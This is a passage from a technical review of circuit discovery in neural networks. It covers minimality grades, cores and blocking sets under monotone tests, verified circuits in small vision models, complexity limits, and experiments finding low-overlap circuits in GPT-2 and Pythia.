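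Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to context distortion. A circuit's components depend on signals from outside it, and when the test replaces those signals, one circuit may outscore another only because it works better with the replacements. To check this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the original signals without changing the circuits. In 96 cases they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, and the correction also held on new prompts. They tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, so the experiment shows that the altered context can produce a misranking but not how often it is the main cause. They also judged which circuit was better using a behavioural test with replaced activations, not direct knowledge of the mechanism.

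Misranking does less harm when researchers report a tolerance set than when they report only the top-scoring circuit. If two circuits have nearly the same score, reporting only the top scorer may discard the better one, but their order doesn't matter when both are in the set. The test may still admit the worse circuit and exclude the better one at the cut-off. This risk is greatest with zero ablation, where the two can differ by tens of points. Researchers can check for the problem by recomputing the set with other replacement values and reporting which circuits remain in it.

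## How can the full set of passing circuits be described without listing every member?

A complete list of passing circuits is usually repetitive. In the two-pathway network, if {A} and {B} are already listed as each reproducing the ordinary output, adding {A,B} tells the reader little. A shorter report would give only the circuits with nothing left to remove, plus a rule for reconstructing the others. Whether such a rule exists depends on the test, and "nothing left to remove" can mean several things.

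### Four grades of minimality

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality, from weakest to strongest. All four apply only to circuits that already pass the chosen test. The last column of the table gives the number of tests needed to find one such circuit in a network with $n$ components.

| Grade | Requirement | Tests to find one |
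|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is such that removing it makes the circuit fail | About $\log_2 n$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component makes the circuit fail | At most $n(n+1)/2$ |
| Subset-minimal | The circuit has no smaller passing circuit inside it | $n$, if the test is monotone (explained below) |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components | No efficient general method |

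A locally minimal circuit can still contain a smaller passing circuit when components cancel each other. Hadad and colleagues give a network with three hidden units whose output is $u - v + w$. For inputs $x$ between 0 and 1, all three units equal $x$, so the output is also $x$. Suppose the test sets removed units to zero and requires exactly the right output. Removing $u$ or $w$ leaves an output of 0, and removing $v$ leaves $2x$. The full network is therefore locally minimal, and a search that removes one component at a time stops there. But removing both $u$ and $v$ leaves only $w$, which gives the right output.

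Cardinal minimality is too strict for describing a set. If one sufficient pathway has two components and a separate one has three, a report of only the cardinally minimal circuits would omit the larger pathway. Both pathways are subset-minimal, so subset-minimality is the useful criterion here.

### Rebuilding the set from its minimal members

Whatever the test, every passing circuit contains at least one subset-minimal circuit, because we can keep moving to a smaller passing circuit inside it until no smaller one passes. If the test is monotone, meaning that adding components never makes a passing circuit fail, then every circuit that contains a subset-minimal circuit also passes, so the subset-minimal circuits determine the whole passing set.

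If a network has four components, a, b, c and d, and a circuit passes when it contains a and at least one of b and c, then six of the 16 subsets pass: {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,b,c}, {a,b,d}, {a,c,d} and {a,b,c,d}. Only {a,b} and {a,c} are subset-minimal. A reader who has these two circuits and knows that the test is monotone can write down the other four. The short list also makes it easier to see that every passing circuit contains a, that b and c can replace each other, and that d is never required.

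Finding one subset-minimal circuit is easy when the test is monotone. The researcher starts with the full network, tries removing each component in turn, and leaves it out if the network still passes. One pass is enough because if removing a component caused a failure early on, removing it later from a smaller circuit would too. The result depends on the order in which components are tried. In the example, trying b before c gives {a,c} and trying c before b gives {a,b}, so a single run finds only one of these.

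### Finding the core with one test per component

The core is the set of components that belong to every passing circuit. Computing it from this definition would require finding all the subset-minimal circuits. If the test is monotone, it is much quicker to remove each component on its own from the full network, because a component is in the core exactly when the network fails the test without it.

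To prove this, suppose first that component $i$ is in the core. Every passing circuit then contains $i$, so the full network without $i$ fails. Conversely, suppose the full network without $i$ fails. Every circuit that lacks $i$ is contained in that network, so by monotonicity none of these circuits can pass. Every passing circuit therefore contains $i$, which means $i$ is in the core.

In the four-component example, the network fails when a is removed and passes when b, c or d is removed on its own, so the core is {a}. A network with 1,000 components has $2^{1000}$ candidate circuits, but finding its core takes only 1,000 tests.

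The result also shows the limits of the standard experiment of ablating one component at a time. With a monotone test, that experiment finds the core and misses every component that has a backup. In the two-pathway network the core is empty, so the experiment finds nothing, even though the output depends entirely on A and B. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that in language models, several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task, so cores may be small there too.

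The core also depends on the tolerance. A looser tolerance can add circuits to the passing set but cannot remove any, so the core can shrink but not grow. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulation of a fly's nervous system, which models biological wiring and is not a trained AI system. The paper examines a published circuit of 148 neurons that suffices for walking. The circuit's performance loss was 0.017. Removing one particular neuron raised the loss to 0.912, but replacing that neuron with a different one gave a loss of 0.078. The substitute circuit fails at a tolerance of 0.05 and passes at 0.10, so the original neuron cannot be in the core at the looser tolerance.

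### Blocking sets

A blocking set is a group of components whose removal leaves no passing circuit. In the four-component example, every passing circuit needs a and at least one of b and c, so {a} and {b,c} are both blocking sets. Every other blocking set contains {a} or {b,c}. Blocking sets show what someone would have to disable to stop a behaviour, so they could guide edits.

With a monotone test, removing a group from the full network once is enough to show whether it is a blocking set. If the remaining network fails, so does every circuit inside that network. The core test is the special case where the group has one member.

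Blocking sets and circuits are related through hitting sets. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. In the example, the minimal hitting sets for the blocking sets {a} and {b,c} are {a,b} and {a,c}, which are the minimal circuits. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets for {a,b} and {a,c} are {a} and {b,c}.

This duality holds for every monotone test, because a circuit passes exactly when it includes at least one component from every blocking set. If a circuit includes nothing from some blocking set, it lies inside what remains when that set is removed, so it fails. Conversely, if a circuit fails, the components outside it form a blocking set, and the circuit includes none of them.

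Either list is therefore a complete description, and a researcher can report the shorter one, which may be much shorter. Suppose 20 components form ten pairs, and a circuit passes if it has at least one member of each pair. Of the 1,048,576 subsets, 59,049 pass, and 1,024 of those are subset-minimal, but the only minimal blocking sets are the ten pairs. If a circuit instead passes when it has both members of any one pair, there are ten minimal circuits and 1,024 minimal blocking sets. Sometimes both lists are long even though the rule can be stated in one sentence. If a circuit passes when it has at least five of ten components, there are 252 minimal circuits and 210 minimal blocking sets.

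### The search for a smallest circuit

Hadad and colleagues use the duality to look for a cardinally minimal circuit. Their algorithm removes single components from the full network, then pairs, then triples, and records each group whose removal makes the network fail. It skips any group that contains an already recorded group. After each group size, it computes a smallest hitting set for the recorded groups and tests that set as a circuit.

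If the hitting set passes, it is a smallest passing circuit, because every passing circuit must include a component from each recorded blocking set and no smaller set does. If it fails, its size is still a lower bound on the size of any passing circuit.

In the four-component example, removing single components yields the blocking set {a}. The smallest hitting set is also {a}, which fails as a circuit because it contains neither b nor c. The algorithm then tries removing pairs that don't include a and finds that removing {b,c} makes the network fail. A smallest hitting set for {a} and {b,c} is {a,b}, which passes, and the search ends after nine tests. Computing a minimum hitting set is hard in the worst case, but modern solvers can often do it quickly and without running the network.

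Hadad and colleagues' algorithms all search for one small circuit, so using the duality to describe the whole passing set extends their work. A researcher would use the solver to list every minimal hitting set instead of finding a single smallest one. The list is complete only if the search has found every minimal blocking set, and the number of groups to test grows very fast with group size.

A search that stops early still bounds the set of passing circuits. Any circuit that contains no component of a known blocking set fails, and any circuit that contains a known passing circuit passes. The remaining circuits are undecided, and a report could state how many there are.

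### What goes wrong without monotonicity

Hadad and colleagues' main example is a network of six nodes with two true-or-false inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Node $v_1$ outputs $x_2$, nodes $v_2$ and $v_3$ output $x_1$, nodes $v_4$ and $v_5$ output the XOR of the two inputs, and $v_6$ always outputs false. The network outputs the XOR of all six nodes, which is true when an odd number of them are true. The identical nodes cancel in pairs, so the network's output equals $x_2$. A circuit passes if it gives this output for all four combinations of inputs.

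Of the 64 subsets, 16 pass. A circuit with $v_1$ passes if it has both or neither of $v_2$ and $v_3$, and both or neither of $v_4$ and $v_5$. A circuit without $v_1$ passes if it has exactly one node from each pair, since the XOR of $x_1$ with "$x_1$ XOR $x_2$" is $x_2$. Including $v_6$ doesn't affect whether a circuit passes. The test is not monotone, since $\{v_1\}$ passes, $\{v_1, v_2\}$ fails, and $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ passes.

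The four grades come apart in this network. All 16 passing circuits are quasi-minimal, and the eight without $v_6$ are locally minimal. Five are subset-minimal: $\{v_1\}$, $\{v_2,v_4\}$, $\{v_2,v_5\}$, $\{v_3,v_4\}$ and $\{v_3,v_5\}$. Only $\{v_1\}$ is cardinally minimal. (Hadad and colleagues present the circuit with nodes $v_1$ to $v_5$ as meeting only the weakest grade. In fact it is locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output.)

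The five subset-minimal circuits no longer determine the passing set. Fifty of the 64 subsets contain at least one of them, so a reader who applied the monotone rule would accept 34 circuits that fail.

The core test also gives the wrong answer. Removing any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ from the full network makes it fail, so the test would put all five in the core. The true core is empty, since the passing circuits $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2,v_4\}$ share no node. Because each of these single-node removals fails, the hitting-set algorithm would record five blocking sets with one node each and return all five nodes as the smallest circuit, when $v_1$ is enough.

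Even if the pass/fail test is not monotone, a component is outside the core if the network still passes without it. The core test therefore includes every member of the core, but it may also include components that don't belong. Any passing circuit that lacks a component rules that component out, and here $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2,v_4\}$ together rule out all six nodes.

Two sentences above were enough to describe all 16 circuits, but they relied on knowing how the nodes combine, which is what a researcher with a real network is trying to find out.

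### Which tests are monotone

In the examples with cancellation, the test sets each removed component to a single fixed value, and the behaviour depends on which components are fixed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter, worst-case test is monotone under certain conditions. This test requires the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance of the full network's for every input in a region $Z$, no matter which input from another region, $Z'$, is used to set the excluded components' activations.

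Adding a component to a circuit cannot increase its worst error if two conditions hold. First, $Z'$ must include all of $Z$. Second, the possible activations must be closed under concatenation, meaning that if some components take their activations from one input in $Z'$ and the rest from another, some single input in $Z'$ must produce the whole combination. Adding a component then replaces its patched value with one already included in the smaller circuit's test, so the larger circuit is tested under a subset of the smaller circuit's conditions.

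The closure condition is very hard to satisfy. In a fully connected network, the first layer's activations determine the second's, so no input can produce the first-layer activations of one image together with different second-layer activations from another. Taken literally, the condition therefore fails whenever the second layer's activations vary within $Z'$. Hadad and colleagues made $Z'$ slightly larger than $Z$ in their experiment on minimality, but they do not report checking closure, so the minimality of the circuits they found is not guaranteed.

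A researcher could guarantee that the test is monotone by letting each excluded component take any value in a range wide enough to include everything the component could compute from the permitted values upstream. This test is stricter because it includes combinations of activations that never occur in the network, so it may reject circuits that work well in practice.

The usual tests on language models, which compare average error on a sample of prompts with a threshold, are not guaranteed to be monotonic. Researchers can test for monotonicity by adding components to passing circuits and checking whether they still pass. A single failure disproves it, while many trials without a failure make the compact description more credible but do not prove it.

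### Experiments with verified circuits

Testing a circuit for every input in a region requires a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs over a range of inputs. Hadad and colleagues join the full network and the circuit into one network with a shared input, so that the verifier can bound the difference between the two outputs. They tried this on four small vision networks. Three classified handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth guided an aircraft along a runway (TaxiNet). The circuit's components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others.

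The one-pass removal search had two versions. One checked each removal on a sample of three images, and the other accepted a removal only if the verifier proved that the circuit stayed within tolerance for all small changes to those images. Both set excluded components to zero. The table gives averages over about 100 searches for each network. "Robust" means that the verifier could prove the finished circuit accurate for all of those changes.

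| Network | Components | Size, sampled search | Robust, sampled search | Size, verified search | Time, verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The verified search guarantees robustness, so all of its circuits were robust. They needed only about one to three more components than the sampled circuits, but the search took minutes, while the sampled search took well under a second. The increase in size was small only because the regions were small. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes five times as large on MNIST, the verified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits were robust.

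Hadad and colleagues found the same weakness when they varied the values of the excluded components. They selected circuits with zero or mean ablation, then allowed the excluded components any activations that similar images would produce. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits stayed within tolerance, depending on the network and the type of ablation. These percentages exclude checks that ran out of time, which made up 31% of the checks for CIFAR-10. A passing set based on a few samples can thus contain many circuits that fail on almost identical images, and a compact description of the set would cover those circuits too.

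Hadad and colleagues ran the hitting-set search on the MNIST network for each of 50 images separately, testing groups of up to three neurons. The network's 34 neurons form 6,579 such groups, and each image required thousands of verifier calls. No circuit from the removal search was smaller than the bound from the hitting set. In some runs the circuit's size equaled the bound, and some of the hitting sets passed the test themselves. If the test is monotone for this network, the circuits in those runs are the smallest possible. The fact that no circuit was smaller than the bound is consistent with monotonicity but does not prove it.

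The same search over the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would involve up to 497,784 groups. Testing each group on sampled prompts in the ordinary way is feasible, but current verifiers cannot handle language models of that kind, so the results would hold only for the sampled prompts.

### Limits on finding and counting circuits

Some of these difficulties would remain with faster verifiers. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, for MLPs with individual neurons as components, finding a passing circuit below a given size is NP-hard, even if the circuit only has to match the network on one input. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. If the circuit has to match on all inputs, the problem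 belongs to a class that computer scientists think is harder still. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit's size only has to be within a fixed factor of the smallest.

The proof for a single input builds a network that encodes the well-known hard problem of finding $k$ people in a group who all know each other. One layer has a neuron for each person, and the next has a neuron for each pair of acquaintances, which is active only if both people's neurons are. There are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs among $k$ people, and the output is 1 only if at least that many pair neurons are active. A circuit with just $k$ person neurons can reach that number only if those $k$ people all know each other, so finding a small enough circuit solves the original problem.

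No connection in this network has a negative weight, so adding neurons to a circuit can never turn the output off. The test is therefore monotone, which makes it easy to find the core and one subset-minimal circuit, but not a smallest circuit.

Adolfi and colleagues show that counting the passing circuits, or only the subset-minimal ones, is at least as hard as any problem in #P, the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP. A researcher who lists some minimal circuits usually has no efficient way to calculate how many others exist.

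Their informal and formal definitions of a "necessary circuit" differ. Informally, it is the neurons that all circuits for a behaviour share, which would be the core. Formally, it is a set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit, which is a blocking set. In the four-component example, {b,c} meets the formal definition, although neither b nor c is in every passing circuit. They prove that finding a blocking set below a given size is NP-hard. The core can still be tested quickly because each core component is a blocking set by itself, whereas the blocking sets in a network with many backups may all be large.

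These results cover the worst case, and trained networks may have structure that makes the problems easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing search methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. They proved that several more modest problems are tractable, including finding a quasi-minimal circuit that matches the network on a given input. They suggest that methods such as ACDC sometimes give interesting results because they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. A quasi-minimal circuit is guaranteed to contain only one component whose removal breaks it, and every other component could be superfluous, so a collection of such circuits is little help in describing the whole passing set.

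### When equivalent circuits arise

The length of even the best description depends on how many circuits the network contains. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, studied this number in small MLPs trained on logical functions. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparse networks correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

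Task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway but had more redundant circuits. This fits Méloux and colleagues' finding that the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn more functions. It also suggests that a large set of circuits can sometimes be described briefly. If most of the redundant circuits are the same pathway with different harmless additions, a list of the subset-minimal ones could be very short.

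## Do all the passing circuits in a language model share a common core?

If the redundant circuits in a language model were one pathway with harmless additions, every passing circuit would contain the same few edges, and a researcher could report those and treat the rest as optional. Xi Chen, Mingyu Jin, Jingcheng Niu and colleagues tested this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* by searching repeatedly for circuits that perform the same task with as few edges in common as possible. They were challenging an assumption they call "functional anisotropy", which is that a single circuit, or nearly a single one, is responsible for each ability of a model.

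### A search that avoids edges already used

Most of Chen and colleagues' experiments concern sheaves, which are circuits that perform the task by themselves when every connection outside them is set to zero. Patching is usually a more lenient test, because patched activations retain much of the network's ordinary activity. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "sheaf" and a search method called DiscoGP. Its sheaves kept 93 to 100% of a model's performance on a task while using 1 to 7% of the model's weights and connections. Chen and colleagues used a version of DiscoGP that selects only connections.

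DiscoGP assigns an adjustable number $l_e$ to every edge $e$ and keeps the edge with probability $\sigma(l_e)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Each training step draws a random selection of edges, runs the network with the other edges set to zero, and adjusts the numbers to reduce a loss. A yes-or-no selection has no useful gradient, so the adjustment relies on a smooth approximation to it. With Chen and colleagues' addition, the loss is

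$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{task}} + a\,L_{\text{size}} + b\,L_{\text{complement}} + \frac{c}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e).$$

The first term penalises poor performance on the task. The second is the expected share of edges kept. The third penalises a sheaf if its complement, the network without the sheaf's edges, can still do the task. The last term, which is new, penalises reusing edges that earlier searches selected. $R$ contains those edges, $E$ contains all the edges, and the sum is the expected number of edges that the new sheaf reuses. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the importance of the other terms relative to the first. The search can still keep an old edge if removing it would raise the other terms by more than it lowers the last one.

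### Pairs of sheaves and series of 20

The main model was GPT-2 small, whose graph has about 32,500 edges when each attention head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. On indirect-object identification, the search found one sheaf with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. They shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, or 4.1%. Both were right on every prompt, meaning that they gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, and the two complements scored about 46%.

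Chen and colleagues describe an overlap this low as close to chance. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9%, so the observed overlap is about twice what chance would produce. This pair also has the lowest overlap they found for this task. In a later series with the same penalty, the first two sheaves shared 12.9% of their edges. Still, one good pair is enough to refute the claim that only one circuit can do the task.

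They repeated the experiment on six subtasks of BLiMP, a collection of grammar tests, and on completing variable names in the documentation of Python functions. The table gives the accuracy and overlap of a pair of circuits found with the penalty, the overlap of a pair that differed only in the random seed, and the results of 20 searches with the penalty.

| Task | Accuracy of the pair | Overlap with penalty | Overlap, seed only | Edges in all 20 sheaves | Edges in any of the 20 |
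|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 11 | 7,382 |
| BLiMP | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 37 | 5,289 |
| "Herself" or "himself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 15 | 5,791 |
| "Herself" or "themselves" | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 10 | 4,890 |
| Singular or plural noun | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 17 | 3,440 |
| The same, irregular nouns | 100%, 99.0% | 6.2% | 19.7% | 9 | 3,252 |
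| The same, after an adjective | 98.5%, 97.0% | 7.5% | 23.5% | 22 | 4,469 |
| The same, irregular and after an adjective | 100%, 99.0% | 6.4% | 25.9% | 25 | 5,063 |
| Python documentation | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 18 | 7,314 |

Two runs of an ordinary search produce circuits that overlap by about 20%, which might lead a researcher to conclude that the method was converging on one circuit. The penalised searches show that a circuit can pass without most of those shared edges. A search designed to produce low overlap is a fair way to look for a core, because one passing circuit that lacks an edge is enough to exclude that edge from the core. However, such a search does not show how much two passing circuits typically differ.

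Chen and colleagues take the small intersections as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core. The ratio of common edges to all edges found is weak evidence for this, since adding runs can lower the ratio but never raise it. The point at which the intersection stops shrinking is more informative. For indirect-object identification, the intersection fell from 918 edges to 213 after the second run, 41 after the fifth and 11 after the sixteenth, and the last four runs removed none. Twenty random sets of edges, each the size of these circuits, would almost certainly have no edge in common, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges instead of 7,382. The searches therefore repeatedly selected some of the same edges despite the penalty.

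The intersections, like any core, depend on the tolerance. All 20 sheaves for indirect-object identification scored at least 98.8%, but one of the sheaves for irregular nouns after an adjective scored only 82%. A threshold that excluded it might leave more than 25 common edges.

Circuits that share few edges can still share many components. The two sheaves for indirect-object identification shared 64.2% of their nodes, but each included around 70% of all nodes, and random selections of that size would share about 54%. The loss does not penalize using many nodes, so we cannot tell from these sheaves whether a few heads are common to every solution. In each model that He and colleagues studied, exactly one pair of heads carried the answer, which is compatible with many different wirings around that pair.

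### Eleven edges, then three

Chen and colleagues ran the 11 common edges as a separate circuit and obtained an accuracy of over 90%. The full sheaves have about 930 edges each and an average accuracy of 99.6%. Nearly 99% of a typical sheaf's edges are therefore missing from at least one of the other sheaves, but those edges account for less than ten points of its accuracy. This suggests that the sheaves have a good deal in common, even though they share very few edges.

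An exhaustive search within the 11 edges found a three-edge circuit that scores 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of a head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Removing these three edges from the 20 sheaves reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from DiscoGP's search, it never found a circuit that scored above 80%.

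Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves an accuracy of at least 99.8%, so none of them is in every passing circuit. Removing any two reduces accuracy to between 31.3% and 31.6%, and removing all three reduces it to 31.2%.

A circuit can need at least two of three edges to pass without needing any particular one. Suppose the correct name leads by 10 points and each edge removed lowers that lead by 6. Without one edge the name still leads by 4, but without two it trails by 2. The core is then empty, and each pair of edges is a blocking set.

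It is less certain that every passing circuit in GPT-2 needs two of the three edges. Removing a pair from the full model proves this only if the test is monotone, meaning that adding edges never makes a passing circuit fail, and here adding edges can lower accuracy. The full model without the three edges scores 31.2%, while the 20 sheaves without them, all of which it contains, average 52.3%. A smaller circuit that lacks two of the edges might therefore still pass. Prohibiting all three edges tests the weaker claim that at least one is needed, and a search that fails to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

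The three edges also lie on a single path, so removing any one of them breaks it. Doing so barely harms the full model, which can therefore work without that path. The large loss from removing two edges must come from breaking other routes that use the same edges, such as those from other components into the layer 10 head and on to the output, rather than from losing the circuit that works alone.

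The wiring may explain how such a small circuit could get 86.7%. An attention head uses its queries and keys to decide which positions to read, and its values to decide what to pass on. Here only the value input is connected, so the head cannot choose positions according to the prompt and averages over all of them. In these prompts the wrong name appears twice and the right name once, so the circuit could do well by lowering the score of the name that contributes more to the average. This is an inference from the three edges, but it is easy to test, because such a circuit should fail on prompts that also repeat the correct name.

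The removals also weaken one of the usual quality criteria, which treats a low score for the complement as a sign that a sheaf has captured all the machinery for a task. All 20 sheaves contain the three edges, so every complement lacks them, and removing two of them from the full model pushes it below 50%. The complements' low scores are therefore weak evidence about the other 900 or so edges in each sheaf.

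A score of 31% is a reason to be cautious about the test, because a network that had only lost the information about the names would score about 50%. This network gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in more than two thirds of the prompts, so setting the edges to zero has pushed it towards the wrong answer.

### Splitting the task by sentence template

Half of the dataset's prompts follow the ABBA template, where the answer is the name that comes first ("Mary and John went out. John gave a drink to"). The other half follow the BABA template, where the answer is the name that comes second ("John and Mary went out. John gave a drink to").

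Chen and colleagues prohibited the three edges and searched for a sheaf for each template separately. They found one for each and describe both as highly functional. Each sheaf uses less than 3.5% of the edges, and the complements score 48.0% for BABA and 49.2% for ABBA. Chen and colleagues conclude that the three edges seem indispensable only when researchers treat the two templates as one task.

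The answer changes because each template alone is an easier problem. A circuit that always favours the first name is right on every ABBA prompt, and one that always favours the second is right on every BABA prompt. Neither circuit needs to detect which name is repeated, and each would score 50% on the mixture. It is still an open question whether the two sheaves rely on word order in this way, but running each one on the other template would answer it.

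A circuit that makes no errors on the mixture must make none on either template, but a circuit that passes on one template may fail on the other. The passing set for the mixture is therefore contained in the passing set for each template, and a smaller passing set can have a larger core. The template results show that neither half of the task needs the three edges, but they do not show that a single circuit can handle both halves while avoiding all three.

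Monotonicity may also fail here. The full model without the three edges scores 31.2% on the mixture, so it can score at most 62.4% on either template. This reduced model contains each of the template sheaves. If a sheaf scores above 62.4% on its own template, adding the rest of the reduced model's edges lowers its score. For any threshold between those two scores, the sheaf passes but the larger circuit containing it fails.

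### The effect of the test on the overlap

Results from three other discovery methods varied from run to run, but the amount of variation depended heavily on the settings. ACDC examines the heads within a layer in an arbitrary order, so Chen and colleagues shuffled that order and left everything else unchanged. Edge Pruning learns which edges to remove, as DiscoGP does, and starts from random values. The researchers ran it with two criteria. One required the circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, and the other measured only task performance.

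| Method and task | Value on excluded edges | Criterion | Average accuracy | Average edges | In every run | In any run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, indirect object | Patched | Full distribution | 90.8% | 353 | 174 | 608 | 28.6% |
| ACDC, indirect object | Zero | Full distribution | 87.5% | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 4.3% |
| Edge Pruning, indirect object | Patched | Full distribution | 97.0% | 499 | 226 | 787 | 28.7% |
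| Edge Pruning, indirect object | Patched | Task only | 98.7% | 320 | 35 | 644 | 5.4% |
| Edge Pruning, Python documentation | Patched | Full distribution | 88.3% | 3,428 | 1,570 | 5,512 | 28.5% |
| Edge Pruning, Python documentation | Patched | Task only | 99.8% | 1,749 | 329 | 3,241 | 10.2% |

In all three rows that combine patching with the full distribution, nearly half of an average circuit's edges appear in every run. Switching ACDC to zero ablation reduces that share to about 14%. Switching Edge Pruning to the task-only criterion reduces it to 11% on one task and 19% on the other. Edge Pruning uses neither zero ablation nor the overlap penalty, so these can't be the only causes of low overlap. A reader who saw only the DiscoGP results would underestimate how much circuits share under stricter tests.

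Chen and colleagues attribute the greater consistency under the full distribution to edges that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. That may be right, since the circuits were larger yet less accurate on the task, by 1.7 points for indirect-object identification and 11.5 points for Python documentation. Whether those edges count as part of the mechanism depends on what someone wants to explain. They can be left out of an explanation of why GPT-2 ranks Mary above John, but a description based on the smaller circuits would omit edges needed to explain the probability it assigns to Mary.

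Some of the variety among circuits may be an artifact of zero ablation. DiscoGP's sheaves for indirect-object identification have about three times as many edges as Edge Pruning's task-only circuits, with similar accuracy. Some of the extra edges may only supply nearly constant signals that a component needs in order to work, like those from the neurons in Yavuz's study of capital cities. Patching supplies such signals without the extra edges. If many edges could supply the same constant, different searches would select different ones, and the circuits would overlap less even if they found the name in the same way. Rerunning the penalised search with patched values would show how much of the variety comes from zero ablation.

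The fourth method, edge attribution patching, has no random element, so Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the prompts. The resulting circuits overlapped less as the edge limit increased. This suggests that the method's edge scores are sensitive to details that should not matter, but it is weak evidence about passing circuits because these circuits performed relatively badly on the task.

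Chen and colleagues also argue that their sheaves are all active during normal operation, unlike the backup components found in earlier studies, which become active only after the main ones are disabled. Running a sheaf alone cannot establish this. It shows only that the sheaf's edges suffice when everything else is set to zero, and a backup that responds to the disruption could pass the same test. To show that two sheaves both contribute to an ordinary answer, researchers would have to measure their effects in the intact network.

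### An argument that low-overlap circuits must exist

Chen and colleagues explain this variety mathematically with what they call the distributive dense circuit hypothesis. It treats each edge as adding a fixed amount to the network's output scores, so two circuits give the same answers whenever their edges add up to nearly the same total. For example, if four edges add 4, 1, 3 and 2 points to the correct name's score, the first two edges and the last two each add 5 points, so the two pairs give the same answer without sharing an edge.

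With enough edges, coincidences like this are unavoidable. Ten edges have 252 subsets of five. If each edge contributes a whole number of points from 0 to 10, any five add up to one of the 51 whole numbers from 0 to 50, so by the pigeonhole principle at least five subsets have the same sum.

The proof applies the principle to the scores on all prompts at once. For a circuit $C$ and a prompt $x$, it assumes that the scores are

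$$z^C(x) \approx z(x) + \sum_{e \in C} J_e(x),$$

where $z(x)$ is a reference score and $J_e(x)$ is the contribution of edge $e$. Let $D$ be the number of prompts multiplied by the number of scores per prompt, $B$ the largest possible contribution of one edge to one score, and $\delta$ the difference in scores that counts as negligible. The proof divides the possible sums into boxes of width $\delta$. Two circuits with $s$ of the $E$ available edges must fall into the same box if

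$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}.$$

To find two circuits with low overlap, the proof uses a count of how many circuits of size $s$ could overlap heavily with a given one. If some box holds more circuits than that, at least two circuits in it must overlap little. Finally, if the correct name leads by more than twice the change in any score, it still comes first after the change.

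The argument explains why alternatives are plausible but does not establish that they exist in GPT-2. One reason is that its condition is harder to meet with more prompts. In the ten-edge example, adding a second prompt raises the number of possible pairs of sums to 2,601, so 252 subsets no longer guarantee a coincidence. The proof counts one edge for each attention head and each MLP, or 156 in GPT-2 small. These edges have fewer than $2^{156}$ subsets of any one size, and there are at least $2^D$ boxes, so the condition cannot hold once $D$ reaches 156, which takes only 78 prompts with two scores each. The graph in the experiments has far more edges, so the condition could hold there for larger datasets, depending on how small each edge's contribution is compared with $\delta$.

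A second difficulty is that two circuits in the same box agree with each other but may not agree with the full model, since both could be wrong in the same way. The proof rules this out by assuming that every circuit under consideration has scores close to the full model's. That amounts to assuming that the circuits are faithful, which is half of what the theorem is meant to show. The experiments do show that the particular sheaves they found are faithful, but this evidence comes from testing those sheaves, not from the theorem.

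The assumption of fixed contributions is also doubtful here. It is reasonable for small changes, where each component still responds in roughly the same way, but a sheaf removes about 97% of the edges, and the contributions of the remaining edges can depend strongly on what is missing. The proof also omits the normalisation steps in a transformer, which rescale each component's input according to everything else in the residual stream.

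### Results from the Pythia models

Chen and colleagues repeated the 20 searches on Pythia-160M, a language model similar in size to GPT-2 small. The intersections were again small, but the results for several tasks are hard to interpret because the sheaves were less accurate. For indirect-object identification, the sheaves averaged 79.6% accuracy, and all 20 shared 39 edges out of 11,470. The result is clearest for the choice between "herself" and "himself", where the sheaves averaged 93.1% accuracy and all 20 shared only four edges out of 7,288.

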